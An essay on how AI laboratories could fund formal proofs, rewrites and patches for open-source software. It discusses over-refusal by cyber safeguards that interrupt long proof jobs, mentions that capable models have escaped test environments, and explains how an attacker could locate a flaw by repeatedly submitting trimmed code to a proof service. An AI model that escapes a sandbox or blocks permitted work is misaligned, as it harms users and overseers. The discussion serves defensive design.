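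Its doubts about adoption have held up better. A research team spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Few people use it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need changes to work with it. When Firefox adopted verified cryptography, the style of the generated code was an obstacle. Verification also has a free-rider problem, because everyone who uses a library benefits from its proof but the library's maintainers do most of the work. Laboratories could help with this problem by paying for proofs that no single user would buy.

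zkSecurity, which sells audits, an AI bug finder and verification, recommends using all of these together. It considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless now, even if the code hasn't changed, because attackers have better tools. When a team fixes a bug, it should also teach its AI scanner to recognise that kind of bug elsewhere.

One of its examples is good evidence for mixing methods. In 2026, hackers exploited two live systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Attackers drained one, and friendly hackers rescued about $1.5 million from the other. In both cases, the developers had not finished a set-up step that prevents forged proofs. Auditors usually treat that step as outside their task, and a proof about the program's logic would normally assume it had been completed. zkSecurity says an AI model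 finds the mistake immediately when given a very simple prompt.

It also calls for experts to attack the proofs themselves, by looking for a missing property in the specification or a difference between the proved program and the one people run. A laboratory that publishes millions of lines of proof could pay outsiders to do this, much as companies pay for bug reports.

### Can safeguards tell a proof from an attack?

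A laboratory could offer proof and rewriting to everyone and restrict exploit writing to vetted users. The two kinds of request usually look different. For example, asking for a Lean proof that a parser stays inside its buffer is unlike asking for a message that takes control of the parser. A proof checker can also confirm that the user received a valid proof, which is hard to misuse.

The difficulty is that a failed proof or a comparison of old and new code can reveal a program's flaws. Anyone can download open-source code, so a laboratory can't tell from the code alone whether the person submitting it is its maintainer or an attacker.

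Anthropic's Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it. The two tasks still overlap enough that a filter looking only for talk of overflows and memory addresses would block a lot of proof work.

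False alarms are especially disruptive to proof attempts because proofs take a long time to run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long agent tasks by mistake, and that an interrupted task will stop if it is running through OpenAI's programming interface. If a safeguard wrongly stopped 1% of running jobs every hour, only 38% of 96-hour proof attempts would finish. Defenders were already complaining of frequent refusals before Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

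Restricting what the model's users receive would work better than judging their requests. A laboratory could run a proof service the way Anthropic runs Claude Security. A user would submit code and choose a standard property to prove, such as never reading or writing out of bounds. If the model proved it, the user would get the proof. If the model found a real flaw, the service would send the details only to the maintainer or to someone who had shown they owned the code. Everyone else would learn only that there was no proof yet.

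This service would also reduce the danger of a model attacking something on its own. A prover needs source code, a compiler and a proof checker, but testing attacks on real systems also requires a connection to them. The laboratory could therefore run each proof job on an isolated machine without internet access and let only the proof and a short report leave it. Such a machine is much easier to guard than an agent with an open connection, although capable models have broken out of test environments.

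The service would need a limit on how often strangers can submit the same code with small changes. Otherwise an attacker could locate a flaw by deleting one function at a time until the result changed from "no proof" to "proof". If the attacker could remove half of the remaining candidates each time and the rest still compiled, a program with 1,000 functions would take only about ten submissions.

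Restricting exploit work only delays the problem. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. By September, OpenAI had rated one such model Critical. O'Shei's main objection is that large companies use the delay to secure their own products, while independent maintainers wait for reports from tools they may not have. Anthropic's Defense tier partly addresses this because it is open to individual maintainers, but they also need time to use it.

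### Patches and people for the maintainers

OpenAI's project Patch the Planet pays outside experts to do much of that work. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), these experts first ask maintainers what they want, then check each vulnerability and proposed patch and remove duplicates before the maintainers see anything. More than 30 projects agreed to take part, including Python, Go and curl, whose maintainer has been very critical of other AI reports. In the first five days, the experts collected hundreds of possible issues, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches.

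Laboratories could make it a general rule to send no report without a tested patch. Testing matters because models in the 1Password experiment often wrote patches that blocked one attack but left the cause in place. A good report would therefore explain the cause, include a test that fails on the original code and passes on the patched code, and list the other places where the same mistake could occur.

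A laboratory may need one model to find a flaw and another to write the report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored worse than the general-purpose Sol on an OpenAI test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

The rule should have an exception for flaws that criminals are already using, because maintainers need to know about those at once, with or without a patch. Waiting for a patch would slow reports of other flaws, but that would do little harm because maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with.

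Outside experts can prepare a patch, but a maintainer still has to accept it. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Funding can't quickly add people who know such a project well, but it can let the existing developers work on it during their working day instead of in the evenings.

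If a laboratory pays maintainers per patch, they have a reason to accept doubtful patches and split large ones. A salary for a year or two also covers the time they spend rejecting bad patches, reading specifications and testing releases. Funding for a rewritten library should last longer, because companies will want to know who will be responsible for the code in five years. Some volunteers will refuse any arrangement that turns a hobby into a job, and a laboratory can do little about that except send them fewer reports.

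An independent organisation might be a better funder than the laboratories. Anthropic has suggested that one could eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Maintainers might trust it more than a company that also wants publicity for its model, and it could choose between proof, rewriting and patching without favouring whichever uses the most model time.

### Which libraries first?

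*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposes a few candidates for proof, including zlib for compression, libcurl for transferring data, and SQLite, a database inside most phones and browsers. Each has at most about 156,000 lines of code, and all three are in so many products that one proof could benefit billions of devices.

A laboratory could rank libraries by the number of people exposed to untrusted input through them, divided by the expected cost of proving them and updating the proofs over five years. The most popular libraries may not be the best place to start. OpenSSL has far more users than a typical file parser, but it changes often, and experts already examine parts of it closely. A small parser that changes twice a year and reads untrusted files would take less work to prove and to keep proved. The laboratory would also need the maintainer's agreement before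 starting, since an unwanted proof soon goes out of date.

### Counting what protects people

Counts of fixed flaws are more useful than the counts of discovered flaws that laboratories like to announce. In June OpenAI reported that Codex Security, its agent for finding and patching flaws, had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged at least 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI deserves credit for counting fixes. But the automatic count is about seven times the human one, and it may include findings that disappeared from a scan because a programmer deleted the code for an unrelated reason. Neither count is much use without the total number of findings and their severity.

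Anthropic's dashboard is better in this respect because it tracks findings from candidate to patch. Browsers, app stores and package services could provide at least estimates of the missing installation figures for some programs.

Proofs and rewrites need their own measures. For a proof, a laboratory could publish how many lines of the library the proof covers, which property it establishes, and whether it applies to the version people are installing now. The unit matters because "proved 123 libraries" sounds better than "proved one way of using each of 123 libraries", even when both describe the same result. For a rewrite, the laboratory should publish how many systems have replaced the old version with the new one.

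Laboratories can game these measures too, by patching trivial flaws to raise the count of fixes or choosing easy properties to prove to raise coverage. Weighting each fix or proof by the number of people it protects would help, although someone would have to estimate that number.

### Four targets

The best division of effort depends heavily on who can change the software and how soon. The table gives a possible division for four targets. The percentages are judgements about how to split each target's total budget, including both model time and people's time.

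| Target | Finding and fixing | Rewriting | Proof | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression library | 20% | 0% | 55% | 25% on review and adoption |
| Web browser | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% on stronger sandboxes |
| Hospital's old device | 10% | 0% | 15% | 75% on isolation and replacement |
| Company's web application | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% on writing down access rules |

zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, has about 55,000 lines of code, a published format and few new features. At Theorem's rate for OpenSSL, a no-crash proof would cost about $24,000. Even if the proof cost ten times that, and a laboratory spent another $200,000 on people to fix the bugs it uncovers, check the specification and help users update, the total would be about $440,000.

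The laboratory would have to choose the theorem carefully. According to ARIA, the Lean team used AI to translate zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That proof is an excellent check on ordinary use, but it covers only files that the compressor produced, and attackers send damaged files that no compressor would write. The library also needs a proof that it handles any sequence of bytes without a memory error. Proving this about the existing C code would let users keep the library they have. If that proof turned out to be too awkward, the laboratory could spend the money on a Rust version instead and test it against the original.

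The Chrome browser has about 50 million lines of code. At Theorem's rate, proving them would cost $22 million if cost grows in proportion to size, and $2.2 billion if it grows with the square of size. Today's methods can't handle most multithreaded programs, so neither sum would buy a proof of the whole browser. Google can ship fixes to users within days, which makes bug hunting unusually productive.

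OpenAI's work on Chrome shows that bug hunting can find flaws that rewriting in Rust wouldn't necessarily prevent. GPT-5.6-Cyber found that the JavaScript engine skipped a check when converting certain values to whole numbers, which could lead to an out-of-bounds read or write in the machine code the engine generates. Rust wouldn't necessarily prevent similar flaws in that engine either. Rewriting makes more sense for the parsers that read images, fonts and other files. The small share for proof could go to the code that checks messages leaving a sandbox. Browser companies can pay for all of this themselves, so the most useful thing a laboratory can give them is early access to each new model.

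A hospital may have a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software. The hospital should then spend most of its money on a separate network and eventually on a new scanner. Until it replaces the scanner, it can protect it with a small gateway computer that passes on only the messages the scanner needs. The gateway's message parser could be small enough to prove correct, like the kernel that confined an attacker on DARPA's helicopter.

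A little bug hunting still helps, because it shows which messages the gateway should block. Staff should do it on a spare machine with no patient attached. A disclosure deadline of 30 or 90 days makes sense when a patch can reach users, but publishing a flaw in this scanner would help attackers for as long as hospitals keep it. The laboratory should therefore give the details to the manufacturer and affected hospitals and publish only advice on isolation. Model credits are of little use, since the hospital mostly needs electricians, network staff and money for equipment.

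A company's web application, such as a payroll site, is probably already written in Java or Python, so memory errors are a minor concern. The likely flaws are missing permission checks, such as a page that lets one employee open another's payslip. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many logic bugs when given the intended rules, so the company's staff should write down who may see and change what.

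A model can then check each change to the site against those rules before release. The company can correct a mistake in its own code the same day, and it needs no special approval to search that code with a public model. Proof is worthwhile for the one function that decides whether to grant a request, provided every page calls it. If some pages do their own checks, the programmers should first move those checks into the shared function.
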